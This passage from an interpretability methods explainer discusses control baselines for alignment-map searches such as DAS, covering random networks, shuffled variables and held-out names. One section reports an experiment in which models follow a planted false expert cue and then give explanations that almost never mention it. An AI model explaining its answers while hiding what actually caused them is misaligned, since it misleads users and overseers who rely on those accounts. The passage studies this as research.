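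They also ran DAS in reverse to build networks with a known mechanism. They kept the map fixed at the identity and used gradient descent to change the network until swapping 12 of the 24 neurons in layer 2 gave the counterfactual labels.

| Network trained to implement | Map | IIA on And-Or-And | IIA on And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or orthogonal | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
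| And-Or | Identity or orthogonal | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These networks are a useful complement to random ones. Even with the least flexible maps, the algorithm that the experimenters did not build in scored 65% to 75%. A score of 75% with a linear map on a trained network is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm, even if a random network scores 50%.

### Language models from the first step of training

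The results are more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues swapped activations in the middle layer of four Pythia models. At every size, a RevNet aligned the randomly initialised model with the ABAB-ABBA algorithm at 100% IIA on held-out sentences. For the two smallest models, which never learn the task, the randomly initialised version scored higher than the trained one.

A perfect score on a random model is suspicious. A random model picks the right name about half the time, so if half of the base-source pairs have the same word order, the bound in the previous section means that a map that transfers only word order could score at most 75%. The RevNets must therefore have corrected wrong answers on pairs where the variable did not change.

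Sutter and colleagues fitted maps at a series of training checkpoints for the 410-million-parameter model, which only starts to get the task right at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
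| Orthogonal | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, close to perfect at the end |

The first row gives no evidence that the model had learned anything. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the second row dips because the model is in a phase where it predicts words mostly from how common they are and largely ignores the context. The hidden state would then have little influence on the output, which makes it harder for a map to steer the answer.

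The orthogonal map's score improves roughly when the ability appears. Sutter and colleagues find it appealing to conclude that the model stores word order linearly and that the rotation finds it, but they write that they cannot make this argument formal.

There are two reasons to be careful. First, on pairs with the same word order, IIA rises automatically with accuracy whether or not the map has found anything, because a harmless swap returns the model's ordinary answer. Second, the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may also be learning the task. It has enough parameters to do so. The model's hidden state has 1,024 dimensions and the intervention size was half of that, which gives 262,144 free parameters for a variable with two values.

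The results mostly held across the five training seeds, except for the model that no map could align and another that never learned the task. With one such failure in five, comparing a single trained network with a single random one could easily be misleading.

### Choosing what to randomise

In the experiments so far, "untrained" meant that all weights were at their initial values. The experimenter can also keep part of what the network learned, and the baseline tests something different depending on which part, if any, they keep.

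| What is random | What stays | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, at their initial values | The architecture | Can the search get this score with no training at all? |
| All weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The architecture and the scale of the weights | Is the difference in score due only to the scale of the weights? |
| Everything except the embeddings | The learned word vectors | Does the score need more than the word vectors? |
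| One block, or all blocks on one side of the swap | The rest of the trained network | Does the score need what those blocks learned? |
| Nothing (an early checkpoint) | Everything learned so far | Does the score rise when the ability appears? |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried several of these baselines on a different interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept.

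Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a large language model explain when each latent is active. Then they tested how well a language model could use the explanations to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

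They also included a control that should fail, keeping the trained weights but replacing each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. Explanations of these latents scored near chance. The same control would work well for DAS. With noise as input, the hidden state no longer contains the names or their order, so no map should score above 50% on indirect object identification. If one does, the labels have probably leaked into the procedure.

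**Initial or matched weights.** Heap and colleagues found that models with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than models at their initial values. They suspect this is because the size of the weights can change a lot during training. For DAS, the scale of the hidden states could affect how easily a map trains, so matched weights are the safer choice when the two networks need different learning rates.

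Whether keeping the trained embeddings matters depends on the variable. To tell ABAB from ABBA, a map only needs to know which name appears twice, and random word vectors are enough for that. But trained word vectors may already contain a variable like "the subject is an animal". If the score stays high when everything except the embeddings is random, the later layers need not have computed the variable. Heap and colleagues also point to Zhong and Andreas (2024), who found that transformers can learn surprisingly capable algorithms when only the embeddings are trained. Those embeddings were fitted to the random layers, unlike the ones in this baseline.

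Neither group randomised single blocks, so the following is a suggestion. Randomising only the blocks before the swap removes any variable they had learned to compute, but keeps the trained layers that turn the hidden state into an answer. If IIA stays high, the map is probably getting the variable from the input and using the later layers only to steer the output. Randomising only the blocks after the swap tests whether the score depends on how the trained network uses the hidden state. Trained blocks that follow random ones receive hidden states unlike those in training, so a low score may come from that mismatch instead of a missing variable.

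**Early checkpoints.** A checkpoint from shortly before the model learns the task is in one respect a stricter control than random weights, because the model has already learned a good deal about language and its hidden states have a realistic structure. But the model may also have learned part of the mechanism before its accuracy improves, so a high score at this checkpoint is harder to interpret than a high score on random weights.

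### Interpreting the gap

When a trained and a random network both score near 100%, the experiment neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model may well track word order, but an experiment that uses an 8-layer RevNet as its map cannot show whether it does. The experimenter can use a less flexible map or find a measure that separates the two networks.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. The latents they list from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at initialisation include ones for "trainers" and "Fest", whereas one from the trained model covers phrases about economic development. Explanations scored about equally well for trained and random models because single words are easy to explain.

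A large gap in favour of the trained network is evidence that training gave the network something the map relies on, though not necessarily the hypothesised variable. Sutter and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps on pretrained models can join two directions that the model does not normally connect.

A small gap can also be misleading, because random transformers preserve nearly everything about their input, while trained networks may discard distinctions that don't matter for the task. This can make a random network easier to align than a trained one that lacks the algorithm, as with the smallest Pythia models. In such cases the random network is too strict a baseline.

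One could also object that the high scores on random networks are not errors. If the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, then a random network with a suitable map satisfies the conditions on every swap between different inputs, and its high IIA is correct. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al.) accepts this premise but concludes that we cannot learn how a particular network works from a definition that nearly every network satisfies. On either view, an experimenter who wants to claim that a network *learned* an algorithm needs a score that depends on training.

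Training gives a network rich hidden states and many directions that steer its output, and a map could use these to get a high score for a variable that the network never computes. The random network can't be used to test for this, so the experimenter has to keep the trained network and change the variable.

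## The shuffled-variable baseline

A shuffled-variable baseline keeps the trained network and replaces the high-level variable with one that the network has no reason to compute. The experimenter works out new counterfactual labels from the replacement, trains a new alignment map on them, and measures IIA again. The family of map, the intervention size, the number of training interventions and the tuning effort stay the same. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

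$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

If a map scores 95% on the real variable and 93% on a meaningless one, the 95% is weak evidence about the network, even if the same search on a random network scores 50%. The experimenter has to train a new map for the meaningless variable, as for the random network, because the old one would score near chance.

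### Control tasks for probes

The idea comes from work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. Many papers treated high probe accuracy as evidence that the network encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

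"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities matched to how often the real tags occur. Each word keeps its tag, so "dog" has the same random tag in every sentence. The network can't have learned this assignment, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The probe has to guess the tag of any word it didn't see in training, so control accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

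They ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly the whole random assignment. On a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent, the large probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer did, and it barely reduced accuracy.

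Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained baseline, and the two controls led to different conclusions. A linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's word vectors. By that comparison, the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network could rely on word identity, which was harder to recover from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang therefore concluded that the probe on the trained layer must have relied on something the network had learned.

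### From probes to interventions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies control tasks to interventions. It has 29 tasks, nearly all from an existing set of English grammar tests. Each task consists of sentence pairs that differ in one feature and therefore need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators" continues with "are".

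Each intervention swapped a single direction of the hidden state between the two sentences, an intervention size of 1. Its effect was how far the swap moved the model's odds from the base's word toward the source's word, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. The overall score was the largest effect at any sentence position in each layer, averaged over layers.

The study covered nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven ways of choosing the direction. DAS trained the direction on the model's outputs, with 400 sentence pairs for training and 100 others for testing. The other methods used only hidden states: a linear probe, the difference between the two classes' mean hidden states, linear discriminant analysis, principal components, clustering, and a random direction.

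For the control, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences in the same groups but replaced the two correct next words with "dog" and "give". In a gender task, sentences that should continue with "he" got the label "dog", and those that should continue with "she" got "give". They took this set-up from *Interpretability at Scale*, in which a variant of DAS had a substantial effect even with irrelevant next words. The table gives effects and selectivities averaged over all tasks for some of the models.

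| Model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity | Means: effect | Means: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 2.23 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

DAS had the largest effect at every model size, usually about three times the probe's. But the probe was more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more, and the difference of means was also more selective than DAS from 1.4 billion parameters upwards.

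The table also gives a lower bound on the effect DAS had with the arbitrary words. Arora and colleagues subtracted the control effect from the real effect at every position and took the largest difference, which was 2.48 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The largest real effect was 9.95, so the control effect at that position must have been at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. DAS could therefore make features such as grammatical gender and number control the choice between "dog" and "give" at least three quarters as strongly as they control the choice between the right words.

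This control is only partly a shuffled variable, because the sentences keep their real grouping and only the output words are arbitrary. The network may well compute the feature that separates the groups. A large control effect therefore shows that DAS can connect a real distinction to words the network doesn't connect it to, but not that DAS can produce a distinction the network lacks. Arora and colleagues note that they could not copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly, because the labels in their tasks depend on the input words.

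Only DAS fits its direction to the output words, so the other six methods should find the same directions for "dog" and "give" as for "he" and "she". Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. The direction DAS finds for the real words could still be the right one. In two tasks that they studied closely, DAS and probing largely agreed on which positions mattered at each layer.

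### Three ways to shuffle

How the experimenter shuffles the variable determines whether a control measures memory, computation or nothing. In indirect object identification, for example, the real variable is the word order, ABAB or ABBA, and the algorithm outputs the base input's second name for ABAB and its first for ABBA.

The experimenter can choose the counterfactual label for each base-source pair by flipping a coin between the base's two names. The coin flips for the test pairs are independent of everything the map saw in training, so every map has an expected held-out IIA of exactly 50%. With 10,000 test interventions, the score will almost always be within about a point of 50%. Selectivity on held-out pairs is then the real score minus 50 points, which anyone can compute without running the control.

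*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this type of control to probes by shuffling whole label sequences between inputs. On a parity task with a baseline of 50%, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. This result helps check that no labels leaked into the probe's input, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

The score on the *training* pairs does measure capacity, because it shows how many arbitrary labels the map can fit. This is the right control for any study that reports IIA on its training interventions. Geiger and colleagues, for example, report an IIA of 1.00 on the training interventions for BERT. If a rotation trained on random binary labels for the same pairs also scored well above 50%, part of the 1.00 would come from the rotation's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

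**A fixed coin flip for every name.** Here the experimenter flips one coin per name and never changes it. The shuffled variable is the coin of the person who gives the object, and the label is the base's second name if the source's coin came up heads. A map can now do well on held-out sentences by storing a table of names and coins. If a share *s* of the test sources have a giver whose name also occurs in training, the ceiling is

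$$s + \tfrac12(1-s).$$

This baseline is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task, and it measures memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for that reason. Real part-of-speech tagging depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the best model for the control memorises a tag for each word. Choosing a map by this control will therefore select one that memorises poorly, but that map may still be very good at computing.

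In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The same question applies to DAS, because the frozen network's later layers help turn the swapped hidden state into an answer, so a high control score reflects both the map and the network.

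The experimenter can instead use a well-defined property of the sentence that the task doesn't need, such as whether the two names have an even number of letters in total. This property has a value for every sentence, including those with new names, so a map doesn't have to memorize values to score well on held-out sentences. It can reach a high score if it can compute the property from the hidden state. RevNets probably computed equality this way on random networks.

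An experimenter can't easily be sure that a language model doesn't compute an unrelated variable. The model probably represents whether the object in the sentence is food, although that has no bearing on who receives it. A map would only need to connect that feature to the choice of name. To use the letter count, the map would probably have to compute it as well. Running both controls lets an experimenter separate a map's ability to connect an existing feature to the choice of name from its ability to compute the variable itself.

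A study can also use the first two designs together to answer different questions about the same data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Selectivity is the probe's AUROC minus the control's, where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the second control, it was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

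### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that 90% of the test sources have a giver whose name occurs in the training data, and that an experimenter gets these held-out scores on a trained model that solves the task:

| Variable | RevNet: IIA | RevNet: selectivity | Rotation: IIA | Rotation: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (real) | 98% | | 90% | |
| Coin flip per pair | 50% | 48 | 50% | 40 |
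| Coin flip per name | 93% | 5 | 62% | 28 |
| Even number of letters | 88% | 10 | 55% | 35 |

With a coin flip per pair, the RevNet looks better than the rotation, because this control just subtracts 50 points from both scores. The other two controls favour the rotation. The ceiling for the coin flip per name is 0.90 + 0.05 = 95%, so at 93% the RevNet has memorised nearly all the names it could have. Its 98% on word order is therefore poor evidence, and the rotation's 90% is stronger evidence.

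The table also has a less obvious problem. The trained model names the right person on ordinary inputs, but a random coin matches the right answer only half the time. If the base and the source have the same coin in half of the pairs, the earlier bound of 1 − *q*(1 − *a*) implies that a map that transfers only the coin's value can score at most 75%.

A RevNet score of 93% thus means that the map changes answers when the shuffled variable hasn't changed. The comparison is also uneven. A map that transfers only the variable can reach 100% on word order but only 75% on the control, so the design alone can account for up to 25 points of selectivity.

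One possible way to remove this handicap, though not an established method, is to scramble the real variable instead of replacing it. Let V be the word order, coded 0 or 1, and W the coin. The control algorithm stores V′ = V ⊕ W, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and its last step recovers V as V′ ⊕ W. The algorithm gives the right answer on every ordinary input, so a swap that leaves V′ unchanged should leave the answer unchanged. The network does not need to store V′ to do the task, and the ceiling is the same as for the real variable.

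### Matching the difficulty

Selectivity is only informative if the shuffled variable is about as easy for the map to handle as the real one. In the hierarchical equality experiments from Sutter and colleagues, RevNets score close to 100% on the trained network, but they also score high on random weights, so much of that 100% doesn't depend on training. If we take *identity of first argument* as the control for *both equality relations*, selectivity on the trained network still looks excellent, at about 50 points (close to 100% against about 50%), because the control is much harder for a RevNet than the equalities are.

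*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference holds only if a map that can compute the real variable by itself can also fit the control. For a RevNet on the equality task, a fairer control would be a different equality that the task never uses, such as whether x1 = x3, with inputs drawn so that it holds half the time.

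A shuffled variable can also resemble the real one by chance. Suppose the real variable is whether a noun is alive, and the data contain eight nouns, four of them alive. There are 70 ways to choose which four count as "alive" in the control, and 17 of these, about a quarter, match the real labels on at least six nouns. With any of those 17, a map that has found only the real variable would get at least three quarters of the control labels right. When the set of items is small, the experimenter should draw several shuffles and report the spread of results. *Refit the Probe* used ten permutations across three model seeds.

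### Trained networks that fail the task

An experimenter can also keep the real variable and use a trained network that has been shown not to use it. The fully trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do indirect object identification. Any information they represent about word order doesn't lead them to the right name, so the ABAB-ABBA algorithm is a false description of them. Sutter and colleagues still aligned both models with the algorithm using RevNets, though not perfectly.

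Sutter and colleagues suggest that the same two models were easier to align at initialisation because small models may saturate late in training and become highly anisotropic, meaning that their hidden states all point in similar directions. The information that distinguishes one sentence from another would then be a small part of each state and harder for the RevNet to extract. They did not test this explanation.

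These networks complement the other baselines because their hidden states come from training on real text and the test uses the hypothesized variable itself. They also show why an experimenter should check task accuracy before interpreting any alignment. Sutter and colleagues justify the competence assumption of Theorem 1 on the grounds that it would be impractical to evaluate a network that doesn't solve the task. Checking accuracy would rule out the two small models, but not a network that solves the task by some other method.

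A small model that fails the task might still record word order in its hidden state and never use it when choosing a name. A map could then find that encoding and connect it to the output, much as DAS connected gender to "dog" and "give". It would still be wrong to claim that the model implements the algorithm, but the map would not have computed word order by itself.

Small models also differ from large ones in width, which changes how much freedom a map has. A better control would be a model with the same architecture and training data that happened not to learn the task, like one of the five 410-million-parameter Pythia seeds.

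### Why a random direction was not enough

A simpler control compares the direction the experimenter found with a random one. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a case in which a direction passed this test but failed against the shuffled-variable baseline.

The experiment tests whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked in the next prompt why they chose X, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert.

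To find out whether the cue still influenced the explanation internally, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that encodes which option the cue named:

1. Run each question twice, with the cue naming X and with it naming another wrong option X′, and take the difference between the two hidden states at the end of the question prompt.
2. Estimate from these differences how much each option letter contributes to the hidden state. The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their two contributions.
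3. Remove the component along that direction from the hidden states of questions that played no part in the fit.
4. Measure how far the model's next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation move towards what they would be if the cue had named X′.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions predicted the differences between held-out hidden states well (R² of 0.95), but removing them shifted the explanation only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. Though tiny, this effect was the largest in the study, and its 95% interval (0.22% to 0.35%) excludes zero. With all three random seeds, it was also larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states.

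Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option letters separately for each training question and refitted the directions with the same procedure. The directions fitted to scrambled letters reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The plan, fixed before the test, required the upper confidence bound on this share to be below 50%, so the result failed.

A covariance-matched random direction tests whether any typical direction moves the output. It probably points mostly along whatever varies most between questions, which may have little to do with the cue. The scrambled directions are still weighted sums of the same cue-induced differences, so they lie in the part of the hidden state that changes when the cue changes, but they no longer correspond to the right letters. If removing almost anything from that part shifts the explanation, only the scrambled control will show it.

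The size of the edits doesn't account for the result. Removing a random direction changed the hidden state about 1.9 times as much as removing the fitted one but had less effect. The scrambled directions made edits of about the same size as the real ones, with median ratios between 0.83 and 1.04.

The scrambling is an imperfect control because it changes which option pairs appear together in the fit, and the scrambled data connect many more pairs than the real data do. Eftekharizadeh therefore calls it a stress test and concludes only that the experiment doesn't establish that the explanation uses the cue.

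This is also a test of removing a direction fitted by regression. When Eftekharizadeh ran an interchange on the same model, replacing the component with its value under the other cue, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. DAS would probably need the shuffled control even more, because it optimises directly for the output, which the regression did not use. For DAS, the equivalent control is to retrain the map on shuffled labels, in addition to any comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

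For DAS, the experimenter should also compare the sizes of the real and shuffled maps' edits. On a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the interchange effect passed all of Eftekharizadeh's criteria, but the real directions changed the hidden state nearly three times as much as the scrambled ones, which could explain the difference by itself. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem in its activation-transfer experiments. It accepts a shuffled edit only if the edit's length equals that of the real edit when rounded to a 16-bit number, and otherwise discards the whole group of measurements.

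## Testing the map on names it has not seen

The untrained-network and shuffled-variable baselines each require a second search for an alignment map. An experimenter can also learn a good deal from the original search by choosing more carefully which inputs to hold out for testing.

### Why new sentences are a weak test

In their main language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both sets. For example, the training set might have a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the test set one in which they find a book. If the map has stored facts about Juana, those facts help with both sentences.

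When the sentences are split at random, almost every name in the test set also appears in the training set. If each name occurs in 20 sentences and the test set is a random tenth of all the sentences, a name in a test sentence is new only if its other 19 sentences are also in the test set. The probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁹. A map that memorises a fact about each name can therefore score up to practically 100%.

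The map can even memorise combinations of names. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million interventions. If the data contained 100 names, each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of different names would appear in the base input about 100 times. Training therefore does not require the map to learn a rule that works for names in general.

In an untrained network, the map probably has to store both how to recognise each name, so that it can tell whether the giver was introduced first or second, and how to make the network output that name. Pythia models use separate vectors for reading a word and for predicting it, and at initialisation the two are unrelated random draws. Gradient descent can find which hidden states push the random later layers towards "Juana", but it can't do this for a name missing from the map's training data.

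### Separate names for training and testing

Sutter and colleagues reran the indirect object task on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another with no names in common. They swapped activations at layer 12.

On the randomly initialised model, no map produced an alignment for unseen names, not even the RevNet, which had scored perfectly when the training and test sets shared names. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA on unseen names, and the orthogonal map scored reasonably high.

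This result is useful because changing the test set, with the map as flexible as before, was enough to separate the trained and random networks, which had the same score when the names were shared. Sutter and colleagues suggest that high IIA on random networks may depend critically on an overlap between the names in training and testing, and they argue that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. In their discussion, they say only that the map "fails to generalise" to new names, but their detailed results show that this applies to the random network and not to the trained one.

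Philosophers of computation faced a similar problem. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the question of which mappings to admit is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new names is a small, concrete version of that idea. It leaves the family of maps unrestricted but requires the map found by the search to work on names that weren't used to find it.

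The trained network most likely contributes later layers that can already pick out a name from the sentence and output it, whichever name it is. The map then only has to change which of the two names they pick. The result is evidence that the trained network has machinery that treats all names alike, which the random network lacks. It doesn't show that the trained network stores word order as a variable. If the hidden states mark a repeated name in the same way for every name, a RevNet could work out the word order from those marks and pass it to the later layers.

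The failure on the random network also has two possible explanations. The map may have fitted the training names but failed to transfer, or it may not have fitted anything. The perfect score with shared names makes the first much more likely, but measuring IIA on the training names would be a worthwhile check because these maps sometimes train badly for no obvious reason.

The result comes from one model size, one layer and one task. Sutter and colleagues repeated their main comparison on five training seeds, but in those runs the map's training and test data shared names.

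### How much a map can memorise

As mentioned earlier, a RevNet could fit the *identity of first argument* algorithm to 1,000 training interventions (over 99% IIA) but not to 1,280,000 (at most 55%). A rough parameter count makes these results unsurprising. The RevNet that Sutter and colleagues mostly used on the 16-neuron network has ten layers, each with two networks that take 8 numbers to 16 and back to 8. If each has a single hidden layer, the whole map has about 5,600 parameters, which is plenty for memorising 1,000 yes/no labels but far too few for 1,280,000. Even if every bit of every 32-bit parameter stored one label, the map could hold only 179,200 labels, about a seventh of the total.

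A very large training set protects against a map that memorises individual interventions, but not against one that memorises names. An 8-layer RevNet on the 410-million-parameter model has roughly a million parameters by the same count. With 100 names, that is 10,000 parameters per name, and adding more interventions with the same names doesn't change that ratio. The number of distinct names is therefore the one to check when judging whether a map could have reached a high score by memorising.

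The equality task also shows that new objects do not always expose a random network. Every test example there contains objects that the map has never seen, yet RevNets scored above 80% on random networks for *both equality relations*. Two differences from the name task probably explain this:

- The map sees millions of different objects in training, so it has to learn a comparison that works for any object.
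- The answer is always True or False. Once the map has found hidden states that push the random layers towards each answer, the same states work for new objects. In the name task, a new name is also a new answer.

If this is right, the test on new names would be weaker for a task with fixed answers, such as a yes/no question about the people in a sentence. It would also be weaker if the map were trained on thousands of names instead of a hundred. Neither prediction has been tested yet.

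For the equality task, where object coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an experimenter could train the map only on objects whose first coordinate is negative and test it on the rest. A map that has learned equality as a general rule should do better on the held-out objects than one that has learned to approximate equality only in the training region.

### A failed search for the carry

A low held-out score can also mean that the search never found anything. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3. One is the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and the other is the final model, which was further trained on preferences and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both write out their reasoning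 before answering.

The high-level variable is the carry that enters one column of the sum. For example, in the base 1232 + 2143 = 3375, no carry enters the tens column. In the source, 4127 + 1238, a carry does, because 7 + 8 = 15. Setting the base's carry to 1 changes the tens digit from 7 to 8, so the counterfactual label is 3385. Dalton chose pairs in which the swap should change only one digit of the answer.

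The search used Boundless DAS, the variant from *Interpretability at Scale* that learns the intervention size along with the rotation. Dalton divided the four-digit problem pairs into 1,024 for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final evaluation. He used the tuning pairs to compare three random seeds for the selected layer and position, then froze the best map before running it on the 64 held-out pairs. This is better than reporting the best seed on its training pairs, as the original DAS experiments did.

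| | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention size (of 4,096) | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact counterfactual answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact counterfactual answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores are one success out of 64 and, for the final model, eight out of 64 (95% interval about 6% to 23%). These scores are very low, but they aren't comparable with the 50% that guessing gets on the equality or name tasks, because the model has to generate the whole counterfactual answer and a random guess would almost never be right.

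The map also scored badly on the tuning pairs, and Dalton does not report a score on the training pairs, so this result should not be cited as memorisation. A subspace of 2,137 dimensions out of 4,096 has about 4.2 million free parameters, so the rotation might have fitted the 1,024 training pairs without transferring to other pairs. Or gradient descent might have got stuck and fitted neither set. For *identity of first argument*, Sutter and colleagues could narrow down the cause because they measured IIA on the training set at two sizes. Any study that reports a held-out failure should also report the training score.

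The split was not especially hard, either. The swap changes the outgoing carry only when the two digits in the column add up to 9, so 90 digit pairs are usable. With two columns and two directions of swap, there are 360 local cases. If Dalton's sampling was roughly even, the 1,024 training pairs would have covered about 94% of them. This map did not do well on the held-out pairs, though a map that had stored a table of digits could have.

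Dalton's linear probes could read the incoming carry from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with 71% and 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value, but none of the interventions controlled it reliably. The carry may be spread over several tokens or stored non-linearly, the layer may have been poorly chosen, the optimisation may have failed, or the model may not use a carry variable of this kind. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and Dalton says they do not rule out a working intervention. They do show that a rotation with millions of free parameters doesn't automatically score well on a trained language model.

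### Choosing what to hold back

Names are one of several things an experimenter can keep out of training. Each choice rules out a different shortcut.

| New in the test set | Example | A high score rules out a map that relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Base-source pairs | Familiar sentences in new combinations | Memorised pairs |
| Sentences | Juana and Kristi find a book instead of a mango | Memorised sentences |
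| Pairs of names | Juana with Kristi, each seen only with other people | A table of name pairs |
| Names | Two people who never appear in training | Stored facts about each name |
| Templates | The giver comes at the start of the sentence | Fixed word positions or stock phrases |
| Number ranges | Train on the tens column, test on the hundreds | A table tied to one column or to particular numbers |
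| Tasks | Ask who gave the mango, not who received it | A link from the variable to one kind of answer |

The rows are not in strict order of difficulty. A map can transfer to new names and still depend on the giver's position in the sentence, so a study of word order should hold out templates as well as names. The task split is probably the most demanding. A network that stores word order might use it in several tasks, but it might also have a separate mechanism for each, in which case a low score is only weak evidence against the original claim.

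The experimenter can also put the new names only in the source or only in the base. New names in the source test whether the map can read word order from unfamiliar names. New names in the base test whether the edited hidden state makes the network answer with an unfamiliar name. If the explanation above is right, the map will fail on a random network at least in the second case. If it fails only there, it has learned something general about word order and lacks only the means of producing the answer.

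The network has to be able to do the task on the held-back inputs, and it may not be when those inputs come from a different number range. Dalton's two checkpoints answer nearly all two-digit sums correctly, but only 68% and 73% of six-digit ones. If a map trained on short sums did badly on long ones, part of the drop would come from the network's arithmetic errors. Measuring the network's accuracy on the same test inputs without any intervention shows how large that part is.

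A good score on every split in the table would not rule out the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe. They define such a feature as joining two directions, one that separates all the inputs by the feature and one that steers any hidden state moved far enough along it. If both directions work on new names, the link between them will too, even if the network never uses it.

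## Comparing a score with trivial alignments and a null distribution

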